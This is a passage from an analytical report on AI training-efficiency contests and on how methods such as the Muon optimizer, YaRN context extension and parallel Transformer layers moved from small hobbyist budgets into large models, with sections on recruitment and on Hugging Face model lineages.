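In the comments, readers argued over whether publishing these improvements could speed up AI development. One objected that the post advanced AI capabilities for their own sake. The contributor replied that most of the changes were "pretty surface level" and that the large laboratories were probably well ahead, and compared the objection to worrying that a school chemistry class might lead to nuclear weapons. Another reader thought biology was a better comparison, because a bright student might find something new in its many unexplored areas. But this reader compared the speedrun to a hobbyist finding a better way to grow a common bacterium, and doubted that it would help well-funded companies much.

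Nobody in the discussion offered evidence about which of these methods the laboratories already used. The contest can produce something useful to large developers, as it did with Muon, which was later used to train models such as Kimi K2. The changes from mid-2025 were much smaller, and some were specific to the contest's hardware and software. For instance, training was noticeably slower when the model had 56 or 72 scaling factors of a certain kind instead of 64, possibly because of how GPUs read memory.

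### Invention, import, recombination and tuning

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 speedrun records by where their ideas came from. Together, the records came from 36 contributors and made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques that contestants had substantially adapted a factor of 3.0, and inventions a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, direct imports account for more than half of the gain and inventions for about a seventh.

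Muon made training 1.26 times as fast, about half of the gain from inventions. By a rough count, another 19 records were inventions, and together they made training about 1.27 times as fast. METR classified the records with help from an AI system, and someone else might classify them differently.

Inventions also looked less valuable because most of them came late. Contestants began with an old recipe and first added techniques that researchers had already published. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the next 57 were inventions. By then contestants had used up many of the easy gains, so even a good new idea saved little time.

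METR has no separate category for recombination, which joins existing ideas in a new way, or for tuning, which adjusts the settings of an existing recipe. Examples from the speedrun show that the size of a gain depends little on how original the idea was.

| Source of the improvement | Example | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Paired Head Attention, a form of attention with no clear precedent | 3.1% |
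| Import | FlexAttention | 30% |
| Recombination | Bigram Hash Embedding, which joins a compact way of storing embeddings from 2017 with ideas from DeepSeek's Engram | 5.3% |
| Tuning | Lowering a limit on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15 | 4.8% |

Changing one number saved a larger share of the time than inventing a new form of attention. The line between these categories is also unclear, and METR counts Bigram Hash Embedding as an invention. But the distinction matters for discovery, because a large laboratory could have read about FlexAttention in PyTorch's documentation but could learn about Paired Head Attention only from the contest or by inventing it independently.

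### Parameter Golf and bits per byte

The speedrun's rule against changing the tokens excluded at least one promising idea. In January 2025 a contestant reached 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, using a better tokenizer with a vocabulary a little over half the size. The run broke the rules because loss per token isn't comparable between tokenizers. A long token is usually harder to predict than a short one, but it also covers more text.

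Parameter Golf solved this problem by scoring models in bits per byte. A byte is eight bits, enough to store one ordinary English letter. The score is

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

L is the average loss per token and b is the average number of bytes in a token. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss into bits. The contest's baseline model had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, with about 2.4 bytes per token, and scored 1.2244, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.04 per token. A model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and about 3.7 bytes per token would get the same score, and so predict the text equally well, with a loss of about 3.14 per token.

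Bits per byte also measures how far a model could compress a text. If a model assigns the next token a probability of p, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. At 1.2244 bits per byte, a megabyte of text would shrink to about 153 kilobytes.

OpenAI accepted entries to Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Contestants had ten minutes to train a model on eight H100s, and the compressed model and its training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, 16 megabytes hold about 16 million parameters, roughly an eighth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

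According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people took part and sent in more than 2,000 entries. Runpod, which rents out GPUs, sponsored the contest with $1 million in computing credits. OpenAI also used the contest to find people to hire.

Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reports that contestants spent only $249,550 of those credits. The company created 5,100 credit codes, worth $25, $500 or $1,000, and people redeemed about 2,700 of them. A $25 code paid for about seven ten-minute runs at $2.74 per GPU-hour, so some contestants may well have needed more. But most of the credits went unspent, which suggests that time, skill or interest limited many people more than the total supply of free computing did.

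### Fast gains, then slow ones

In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed all 2,037 pull requests, the proposed changes to the contest's public code that people used to submit entries. They removed duplicates, entries without a usable score, and 48 entries with scores so low that validation data had probably leaked into the model. That left 1,430 entries. Contestants had reported most of the scores themselves, and OpenAI had verified only 61.

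| Period | Best verified score at start and end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.2244 to about 1.12 | about 0.10 |
| 23 March–22 April | about 1.12 to 1.064 | about 0.06 |
| 23–30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | about 0.007 |

The score improved by about 0.02 a day in the first five days, 0.002 a day in the next thirty and 0.0009 a day in the last eight. This slowdown would be expected if the search were thin-tailed, but Brunborg's late jump in the speedrun is a reason not to assume that large gains had run out. OpenAI later accepted an entry from 1 May that scored 1.057.

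Many of the early gains came from correcting a deliberately simple baseline. The baseline divided the validation text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had to predict the first tokens in a block with hardly any context. Contestants instead moved forward only 64 tokens at a time, which gave the model 960 earlier tokens of context. This improved the score by 0.032, nearly a fifth of the contest's total gain, without changing the model, but scoring took 16 times as much computing.

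Other contestants fit more parameters into the 16 megabytes. They stored each parameter in six bits instead of eight, which freed about 4 megabytes, and used the space to add two layers and widen part of each layer. Reducing the precision after training usually damages a model, so they simulated the rounding during training to let the parameters adapt to it.

The next month's improvements took more work. Contestants moved to the larger vocabulary, and some ran the same layers more than once, which makes a network deeper without adding parameters. In the last week, the best verified entries also adapted the model to the validation text during scoring.

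### Why most gains vanish among the strongest entries

Paudel and Sheshappanavar searched the entries for 84 techniques. For each technique, they subtracted the average score of the entries that used it from the average score of those that did not. Lower scores are better, so a positive difference means that entries with the technique did better on average. They then repeated the comparison using only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10.

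| Technique | Entries that used it | Difference among all entries | Difference among the 429 strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram backoff | 28 | 0.180 | 0.080 |
| PPM, an older text-prediction method | 57 | 0.111 | 0.025–0.032 |
| Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to attention | 50 | 0.076 | 0.025–0.032 |
| GPTQ, a way to round parameters with less damage | 664 | 0.155 | slightly negative |
| Brotli, a file compressor | 310 | 0.149 | slightly negative |
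| Running the same layers repeatedly | 405 | 0.079 | slightly negative |

Timing explains much of the difference between the two comparisons. Suppose a technique has no effect but becomes popular late in the contest. 100 early entries without it score 1.20, while 20 late entries without it and 100 late entries with it all score 1.08. The entries without the technique average 1.18, so it appears to improve the score by 0.10. Among entries below 1.10, the apparent benefit disappears because both groups average 1.08.

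The second comparison, however, makes useful techniques look weaker than they are because it selects entries by their scores. Suppose that scores without a technique are spread evenly from 1.06 to 1.16, and that the technique lowers every score by 0.03. Among entries below 1.10, the average would be 1.08 without the technique and 1.065 with it, a difference of 0.015. The comparison would miss half of the benefit because it leaves out entries that would have scored below 1.10 only with the technique.

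GPTQ and Brotli may therefore have been useful, even though they did not distinguish the best entries from other good ones. Some common techniques appeared in nearly every strong entry, so there were few strong entries without them for comparison. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe their results as correlations, and only ablations could show what each technique contributed.

### N-gram statistics from the 1980s

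N-gram backoff predicts the next token from counts of what followed the same sequence before. If the last five tokens have never occurred together, it tries the last four, then the last three, and so on. Slava Katz published a version of this method in 1987, and PPM, which works in a similar way, dates from 1984. Parameter Golf contestants blended these predictions with the network's:

P = λ × P(network) + (1 − λ) × P(n-gram)

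Here λ is the weight on the network's probability. Suppose the network gives the right token a probability of 0.05, the n-gram counts give it 0.9, and λ is 0.7. The blend gives 0.305, which reduces the loss on that token from 4.3 bits to 1.7. If the counts instead give the right token a probability of 0 and the network gives it 0.5, the blend gives 0.35, and the loss rises from 1 bit to 1.5. Blending can therefore help overall even if the counts are often wrong.

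This should be most useful for a very small network, which has little room to store names, phrases and passages that recur word for word. The counts also need no training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar list later systems that applied the same idea to much larger models, including one from 2024 that combined n-gram counts with leading language models of the time.

But the size of the n-gram advantage in Parameter Golf is doubtful. Every entry in the second comparison scored below 1.10 (lower is better), and those with n-gram backoff scored 0.080 lower on average than those without it. Their average must therefore have been below 1.02, while the best verified score in the contest was 1.058. Most of the advantage must come from scores that OpenAI never verified. Only about 5% of the 429 entries used n-gram backoff, so a few invalid scores could have had a large effect.

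Such mistakes are easy to make. The blended probabilities for all possible tokens must add up to 1, and the program must not use a token to help predict itself. Breaking either rule can give a useless model an excellent score.

The speedrun provides better evidence that n-gram statistics can help. Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the network information about pairs of adjacent tokens, cut the training time by 5.3%, and Brunborg's hints from longer sequences cut it by 83%. Adding n-grams to a neural network helped in both contests despite their different rules, although both measured success by how well the model predicts FineWeb text.

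### Copying, coding agents and invalid entries

Most people who entered Parameter Golf mentioned using coding agents. OpenAI found that the agents helped newcomers understand unfamiliar code and made unusual ideas easier to try. The agents also increased the number of near-copies. Many participants submitted small changes to the leading entries, so good ideas spread quickly and other people refined them.

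Number 60, one of the leading entries that OpenAI highlights, combined improvements from two or three earlier entries and then made a deeper model work. Contestants also adopted GPTQ in steps. One successfully used a simplified version, and another later built on a third person's entry to use the full method. This sharing spread existing ideas among contestants, but it also produced better results than any of the separate entries had.

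Ideas moved between the contests too. OpenAI credits one Parameter Golf entry with introducing "from scratch" both a blend of each token with the previous one and a table of features for adjacent pairs of tokens. Neither was new, though the contestant may have arrived at them independently. A speedrun contributor had described the first, called smearing, in 2025, and the second had appeared in the speedrun as Bigram Hash Embedding. In the other direction, a form of attention called XSA appeared in Parameter Golf in March 2026 and later in a speedrun record.

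Entries varied despite the copying. Paudel and Sheshappanavar looked at the 12 most common techniques among the 429 strongest entries and found 222 different combinations, the most common of which appeared in only 6% of entries. This may overstate the variety, because they identified techniques by searching for keywords, and identical models could be described differently. The combinations also fall within a fairly narrow range of methods.

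OpenAI's separate track for experimental entries encouraged people to try less conventional ideas. OpenAI's 15 favourites from the track included models that do not generate text one token at a time and models that learn their own tokens. Half of the entries on its leaderboard beat the original baseline. The best scored 1.12, which matched the best verified score five days into the contest but was well short of the final record.

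The copying also spread mistakes. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and continued in the same direction. OpenAI received hundreds of entries on some days, too many for its staff to inspect, so it built an AI system to flag entries for human review. Participants in Parameter Golf came close to submitting false successes faster than anyone could check them, even though each entry took only ten minutes to train.

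AI agents have also taken part in the speedrun. Four of the 77 records that METR classified are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 attempts by AI models working on their own.

### Limits of one score at one scale

Both contests reward whatever improves the score, even if it doesn't make the model better for other purposes. Brunborg's hints make a language model much more accurate at predicting advertisements and famous quotations, but the speedrun doesn't test whether the model reasons or follows instructions better. The Tencent tests showed that a low loss doesn't guarantee good benchmark scores.

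The time and computing that a contest doesn't count also affect which methods do well. The speedrun doesn't count the time its software takes to compile, which was about five minutes in early 2025. The sliding window in Parameter Golf needs 16 times as much computing to score the text, which would be a serious drawback for a company serving millions of users. Because both contests use H100s, an idea that suits another kind of chip has little chance of setting a record.

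Entrants in each contest also all try to improve their score on the same validation text. The speedrun's significance test guards against a lucky run, but not against a recipe that happens to suit that text. After thousands of trials, some of the accepted changes may have been accepted for that reason. A final test on hidden text, as in TasteVal, would show how much of the improvement carries over to other text.

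Both records leave out failed experiments, so the odds of success are unknown, as with Barnett's catalogue. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the credits that Parameter Golf contestants spent would pay for about 68,000 ten-minute runs, or more than 30 for each pull request. The real number was probably lower because the credits also paid for installing software and scoring models, although some contestants may have used their own hardware.

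The contests can't measure the effect of cheap access either, because some contestants could have done similar work elsewhere. A lottery for credits, which NAIRR could use, would deal with this problem.

Improvements found in small models need to be tested separately in larger ones. The speedrun's organisers acknowledge on the project page that some of their methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. They tested the October 2024 recipe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the size of the original. The resulting model matched the largest version of GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The recipe included Muon but predates most of the contest's other inventions.

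## Methods that went from small budgets into large models

Muon, the optimizer used in that 1.5-billion-parameter test, has since been used to train models hundreds of times larger. At least two other methods also moved from small budgets into large models. Hobbyists worked out how to make language models read longer texts, and volunteers rearranged the layers of the Transformer. For all three methods, public records show who had the idea, who supplied the computing and what large companies added.

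### How Muon works

Most of a Transformer's parameters are in matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of outputs. AdamW ignores this structure and scales the update to each parameter separately. Muon works on the whole matrix at once. Each training step has three parts:

M_t = μM_(t−1) + G_t

O_t = UVᵀ, where M_t = UΣVᵀ

W_t = W_(t−1) − ηO_t

G is the gradient, W the matrix of weights and η the learning rate. M is the momentum, a running total of gradients in which older ones count for less, at a rate set by μ (usually 0.95). UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M. U and V contain the perpendicular directions in which M acts, and Σ contains the singular values, which are the amounts by which M stretches them. Muon keeps the directions and replaces every singular value with 1, which makes the matrix orthogonal.

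Suppose M has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 9 and 1. If the optimizer used M directly, the update would change the layer's response to (1, 1) nine times as much as its response to (1, −1). Muon instead uses the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which change both responses equally. If M were the first gradient, AdamW would keep little more than the sign of each number, giving the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). That update would not change the response to (1, −1).

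Calculating the decomposition exactly is too slow to do at every step, so Muon approximates it by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then repeats this calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each repetition leaves the directions unchanged and replaces each singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. For the example above, the values change as follows.

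| Repetitions | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The result has the rows (0.73, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.73), close to a multiple of the exact answer. The singular values never settle at 1, but Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, found that values between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm. He chose these coefficients because they raise small singular values quickly.

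Jordan tentatively suggests that this helps because a few directions dominate ordinary updates, while rarer directions contribute little but are still important for learning.

### Forerunners of Muon

Most of the method's components already existed. Numerical analysts developed Newton–Schulz iteration to make matrices orthogonal around 1970. In 2015, David Carlson and colleagues made gradients orthogonal using exact singular value decomposition or a randomised version of it. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a similar optimizer in 2022, but in their best set-up it performed worse than ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

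The closest relative is Shampoo, which researchers at Google and Princeton published in 2018. It keeps running totals built from past gradients and uses them to rescale each new one. If it used only the current gradient, its update would be

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

which is Muon's update without momentum. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in 2024 and suggested Newton–Schulz iteration as a way to calculate it. They sent Jordan their paper. Jordan applied momentum before making the matrix orthogonal, found coefficients that needed only five repetitions, and showed that the calculation worked in a fast, low-precision number format.

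Orthogonal gradients needed a faster calculation, and a contest against well-tuned competing methods to show whether they worked. A lack of GPUs had not held the idea back, because Carlson's and Tuddenham's teams had enough compute to try it.

Cheap computing helped in testing Muon. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight H100s took 10 hours with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours to reach the same result with AdamW. Many people could afford the 80 GPU-hours for the Muon run, but Muon's developers also had access to many more through a collaborator, Yuchen Jin. Jin, a co-founder of the GPU rental company Hyperbolic, ran the tests on larger models and supplied most of the H100-hours.

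### What Moonshot and other companies added

When Jordan described Muon in 2024, nobody knew whether it would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, studied the question. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report that Muon's advantage at first shrank as they trained larger models on more data, and that they made three changes in response.

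With Muon, the weights and layer outputs grew too large for the number format to represent precisely, so Liu and colleagues added weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the loss fell faster at first without weight decay but ended lower with it.

They also corrected the size of the updates. If a matrix has A rows and B columns, the typical entry in Muon's update is 1/√max(A, B). That is 0.016 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix but only half as much if one side is four times as long. The new rule is

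W_t = W_(t−1) − η(0.2 × √max(A, B) × O_t + λW_(t−1))

where λ sets the weight decay. The typical entry is now 0.2 for every shape, similar to AdamW's, so a company can keep the learning rate it has already tuned for AdamW.

The third change let Muon run on a large cluster. AdamW can update each parameter separately, so a cluster can divide the parameters among its GPUs in any way, but Muon needs the whole matrix to calculate an update. Liu and colleagues wrote software that collects the pieces of the matrix, calculates the update and keeps only the part each GPU needs. This requires at most 25% more communication than AdamW.

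Moonshot then trained two 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on 1.2 trillion tokens each, one with Muon and one with AdamW. The Muon model scored 37.2 on a programming test, compared with 29.3 for the AdamW model, and 19.8 on a mathematics test, compared with 16.1. The two were almost equal on general knowledge, and the Muon model was slightly worse on one reasoning test. Each run would cost about $31,000 on efficiently used H100s, which is more than most hobbyists can afford but a small expense for a company.

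Kimi K2, released by Moonshot in July 2025, was a much bigger test. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2*, the model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By a rough calculation, its training took 26,000 times as much computing as Jordan's 1.5-billion-parameter run.

At this scale another problem appeared. Attention compares a query from one token with a key from another, and their product, called the attention logit, determines how much the first token draws on the second. With Muon, some logits grew so large that training could become unstable. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit after every step. The company's Kimi website gives the rule as

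η = min(t / largest logit, 1)

where t is a chosen limit and η is a shrinking factor, not the learning rate. QK-Clip multiplies the query weights by η^α and the key weights by η^(1−α). Suppose the limit is 100, the largest logit is 400 and α is one half. Then η is 0.25, both sets of weights are halved, and the logit falls to 100. Moonshot calls the combination MuonClip and reports that K2's loss never spiked during pretraining.

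Other Chinese companies made their own changes to Muon. Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 in 2025 and then for GLM-5. The attention layers in these models are divided into "heads", and for GLM-5 the company applied Muon separately to each head's part of the matrix. In a small test on the speedrun's model, *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) found that the model learned faster at first with this method, but finished behind one trained with Muon applied to the whole matrix. Applying Muon to groups of several heads worked better than either method.

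*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan's and Moonshot's work, and uses Muon to train most of the model and AdamW for parts such as the token embeddings. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip because its model normalises the queries and keys before comparing them.

PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling rule and Moonshot's. Small groups can therefore use what Moonshot learned from its large runs without repeating them.

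### How much better Muon is than AdamW

Estimates of Muon's advantage vary widely. Moonshot's estimate, based on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, is the highest. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, found a smaller saving. The Stanford comparison of eleven optimizers, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, has a sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), which tested a modified version of Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested the largest models of the five studies.

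| Comparison | Total parameters | Result for Muon relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5 billion | About 48% less compute for the same loss |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 0.1–4 billion | 10–15% fewer tokens for the same loss |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 0.1–1.2 billion | Up to 1.4 times as fast at the smallest size, 1.1 times at the largest |
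| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* | 1.2 billion | 1.1 times as fast, or 1.2–1.3 times with the modified version |
| *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* | 30 and 72 billion | Equal or better benchmark scores, with a larger lead when batches are larger |

Poor tuning of AdamW could explain some of the variation. The Stanford team made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe. But Moonshot searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, so poor tuning does not obviously explain its large estimate.

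Moonshot's results give two reasons for caution. The curves Liu and colleagues fitted imply that Muon's advantage shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute, though this figure is very uncertain because they rounded the exponents heavily. They also compared their two 16-billion-parameter models before lowering the learning rate at the end of training, and the Stanford team found that the ranking of optimizers can change during that stage.

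The best optimizer also depends on the amount of training data. A common rule, based on the Chinchilla study, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. When the Stanford team used eight times as many, two other optimizers that work on whole matrices, Soap and Kron, did better than Muon.

An experimenter's hardware can affect which optimizer looks best. Another research team, working mainly with one to eight H100s and small batches, found that two modified versions of AdamW beat Muon. The Stanford team had TPUs equivalent to about 12 H100s and used larger batches, and Muon won in its experiments. Large companies need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so Muon may suit them better than it suits a hobbyist with one GPU.

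Muon also takes longer per training step. Jordan estimated that it would add only 0.5% to the operations needed to train the largest Llama 3 model, but *Dion* (2025) points out that existing software for large clusters repeats some of the work on many GPUs. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that Muon's iteration takes 2–17% of total training time, depending on the set-up, and presents a method that cuts that time by 40–50%.

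Even a modest advantage can save a lot of money in a large training run. K2's pretraining would cost about $5.7 million on efficiently used H100s. If AdamW would have needed 10% more computing, Muon saved about $570,000 on that run.

People who only fine-tune existing models gain much less from the Muon optimizer. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Muon did slightly worse than Adam on all four tests. Muon worked best when they used it for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

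### Context extension

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Llama, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens. It uses rotary position encoding, a method that the Chinese researcher Jianlin Su had introduced in 2021. The encoding divides the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. At position m, pair i rotates by

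m × b^(−2i/d)

where d is the length of the query and the base b is 10,000. The first pairs turn quickly and the last ones very slowly. Over 2,048 tokens, Llama's fastest pair makes 326 full turns and its slowest less than a twentieth of one. Longer texts produce slow-pair angles that the model never saw in training, and its predictions quickly become useless.

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev described a simple solution, which was to divide every position by a constant. With a constant of 4, position 8,000 becomes 2,000, which is within the range the model was trained on. A short fine-tuning run with LoRA helps the model adjust to the closer spacing. A few days later Meta published the same method, called position interpolation. Meta's paper describes the hobbyist's post as concurrent work that its team learned about just before publication.

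Dividing every position also squeezes the fast pairs, which help the model distinguish neighbouring tokens. Later that month a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed raising the base instead:

b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

Here s is the factor by which the length should increase. For Llama, d is 128, so a fourfold increase raises the base to about 40,900. This leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by a factor of four. The method worked without any training, though very long texts still caused problems.

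YaRN, published in August 2023, combined these ideas. It leaves a pair unchanged if the pair makes more than 32 full turns within the original window, and slows it by the full factor s if it makes less than one. Pairs in between get a mixture of the two. YaRN also makes attention slightly more selective by multiplying the logits by (0.1 ln s + 1)². Bowen Peng, who wrote the bloc97 posts, wrote the paper with Jeffrey Quesnelle, Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole. They reported needing a tenth as many tokens as earlier methods.

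The main training run for the 7-billion-parameter model took 400 steps on about 1.7 billion tokens. By a rough calculation, repeating it would cost about $300 on efficiently used H100s, although texts this long need several GPUs for memory alone. The YaRN paper thanks the image generation company Stability AI and others for the computing.

Large developers soon used these methods. Meta raised the RoPE base to 1 million for Code Llama in August 2023. DeepSeek-V3's technical report describes two YaRN stages of 1,000 steps each, which extended the model's context window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000. The extension took 119,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $326,000 at $2.74 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Moonshot's Kimi K2 also use YaRN.

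Open weights mattered more here than cheap chips did. Anyone with one GPU could test a change to the rotation formula in an afternoon, but only because Meta had already used more than 80,000 GPU-hours to train even the smallest Llama model. The hobbyists probably contributed mainly by speeding up and improving a method that Meta would have published anyway, at least in its simplest form. The case for an original contribution is stronger for bloc97's correction and YaRN, which Meta's paper did not include.

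### GPT-J and parallel layers

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki trained EleutherAI's GPT-J on 402 billion tokens. They used 256 TPU cores from TPU Research Cloud for about five weeks, at Google's expense. The same number of operations would cost about $28,000 on H100s at today's prices, but would have cost much more on 2021 hardware.

Each block of a standard Transformer has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Leaving out a normalisation step before each layer, the output is

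y = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x + Attention(x))

The feed-forward layer has to wait for the attention layer. Wang and Komatsuzaki gave both layers the same input, so that they could run in parallel:

y = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x)

When a model's layers are divided among many chips, the chips have to combine their partial results after each layer. The parallel layout lets them do this once per block instead of twice.

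In 2022 Google used this layout for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The PaLM paper credits the layout to Wang and Komatsuzaki and reports that it made training about 15% faster at large scale. The layout slightly reduced the quality of a model with 8 billion parameters but not of one with 62 billion, so Google assumed it would do no harm at 540 billion. A group that could only afford the smaller test might have rejected the idea. Many later models, including Llama and DeepSeek-V3, use the standard layout, so evidently not all developers found the benefit large enough to switch.

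Access to computing mattered more here than in the other two cases. The layout is simple enough to try on a laptop, but its advantage appears only when a model is spread over many chips, and volunteers could not have rented hundreds of TPU cores for five weeks. Google's free programme led skilled people to work on a problem they would not otherwise have faced. Google also benefited directly, so GPT-J is weak evidence about what people do with small amounts of computing they pay for themselves.

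### Hiring people instead of copying methods

A company can also benefit from outside experiments by hiring the people who ran them. OpenAI used Parameter Golf for recruitment, and Jordan now works there, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*. Su, who invented rotary position encoding while at a smaller company, helped adapt Muon at Moonshot.

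In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) measured how much a published paper helps someone get hired. They followed about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so they could give more weight to rejected authors whose paper ratings and careers resembled those of accepted authors. Luck also affects which papers are accepted. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a second set of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

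Having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm over the next three years by 4.4 percentage points, and by 5.7 points for students and postdoctoral researchers. The top firms are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Accepted papers still had slightly higher average ratings after the weighting, so a small part of the effect may reflect better work.

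For early-career women, acceptance increased the chance of a permanent-track university job but had no lasting effect on moves to top firms. For men it was the other way round.

The typical accepted paper about foundation models used only four GPUs, so a person with a small budget can produce the kind of evidence that gets researchers hired. But Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who had already written a paper, and acceptance did not change how much computing they had. Their result shows that firms respond to visible evidence of skill, but it does not show whether cheap computing lets more people produce that evidence.

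Hiring by companies can also reduce the amount of published research that others can learn from. Five years after moving to top firms, researchers published 46% fewer AI papers a year than expected, based on a comparison with people who took permanent-track university jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this results in roughly 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year, although the researchers who moved became more likely to publish highly cited AI work. Some of the missing research presumably continues inside the companies, with much larger computing budgets.

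### Failed methods and private discoveries

Muon, YaRN and parallel layers are famous because large companies used them, so they can't show how often outside experiments succeed. Most new optimizers go unused. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted by the Simons Foundation, describes "this giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* lists ten optimizers, Muon among them, that their developers claimed were 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. In 2025 it said the field had not adopted them, with the notable exception of Muon's use in Kimi K2. One in ten can't be taken as the success rate of outside experiments, because the list includes only optimizers with impressive published results, not ideas that failed before anyone wrote a paper. Some of the ten also came from companies.

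Starting from the methods in use and tracing each one back gives a fairer picture of where they came from. Barnett's catalogue took this approach, and 29 of its 36 innovations came from companies. This suggests that Muon and YaRN are unusual.

The search can pay for itself even if few experiments succeed. Suppose 10,000 people each spent $500 on experiments, $5 million in total, and Muon was the only useful result. At a saving of $570,000 per run, about nine training runs the size of K2's would recover the money. This ignores the value of the experimenters' time, and most of the savings would go to companies that hadn't paid for any of the failed experiments.

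How much the outsiders added also depends on how soon a company would have found the same method. Meta had position interpolation at almost the same time, but it is not known how long a company would have taken to find Muon. Google and Meta had both built versions of Shampoo, a closely related method, for large clusters before 2024, so one of them might have found Muon within a year or two. Muon was new to Moonshot, which openly built on Jordan's work. Some other frontier laboratories may already have had it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the optimizers behind their leading models.

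## What most people build: adapted models and repeated experiments

Few people who train models with cheap computing invent methods like Muon or YaRN. Most start from a model that a company has pretrained, and many share the result on Hugging Face, which by December 2026 hosted more than 3 million public models. Its records show which models people adapted and what they changed, but rarely whether anyone used a new method.

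### Family trees of models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. People who upload an adapted model can label it with its parent model and the kind of adaptation. The kinds are full fine-tuning, adapters (small sets of added weights, such as LoRA's), merges of two or more models, and quantised copies, which store each parameter in fewer bits. Following the labels from child to parent gives a family tree.

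One tree starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct children, 13 are quantised copies and five are fine-tuned models. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

Many people who adapt a model don't label its parent, so the true share of adaptations must be higher than the labels show. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, or about 10% of all the models. Their comparison of licences, which covered all kinds of adaptation, used 320,065 links, or about 17%. About a fifth of the fine-tuned children came from a parent that was itself a labelled fine-tune, so people build on each other's adaptations as well as on the companies' models.

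### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues then measured how much related models resemble each other. They turned each model's labels into a list of numbers, v, which counts how often each term appears and gives rare terms more weight. The similarity of two models is

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

This measure is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the models share no terms. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. Two children of the same parent also resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. So people tend to change the same things in the same direction, since unrelated changes should leave each child more like its parent than like the other child.

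| Trait | Typical change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases, often moving from a general task to a more specific one |
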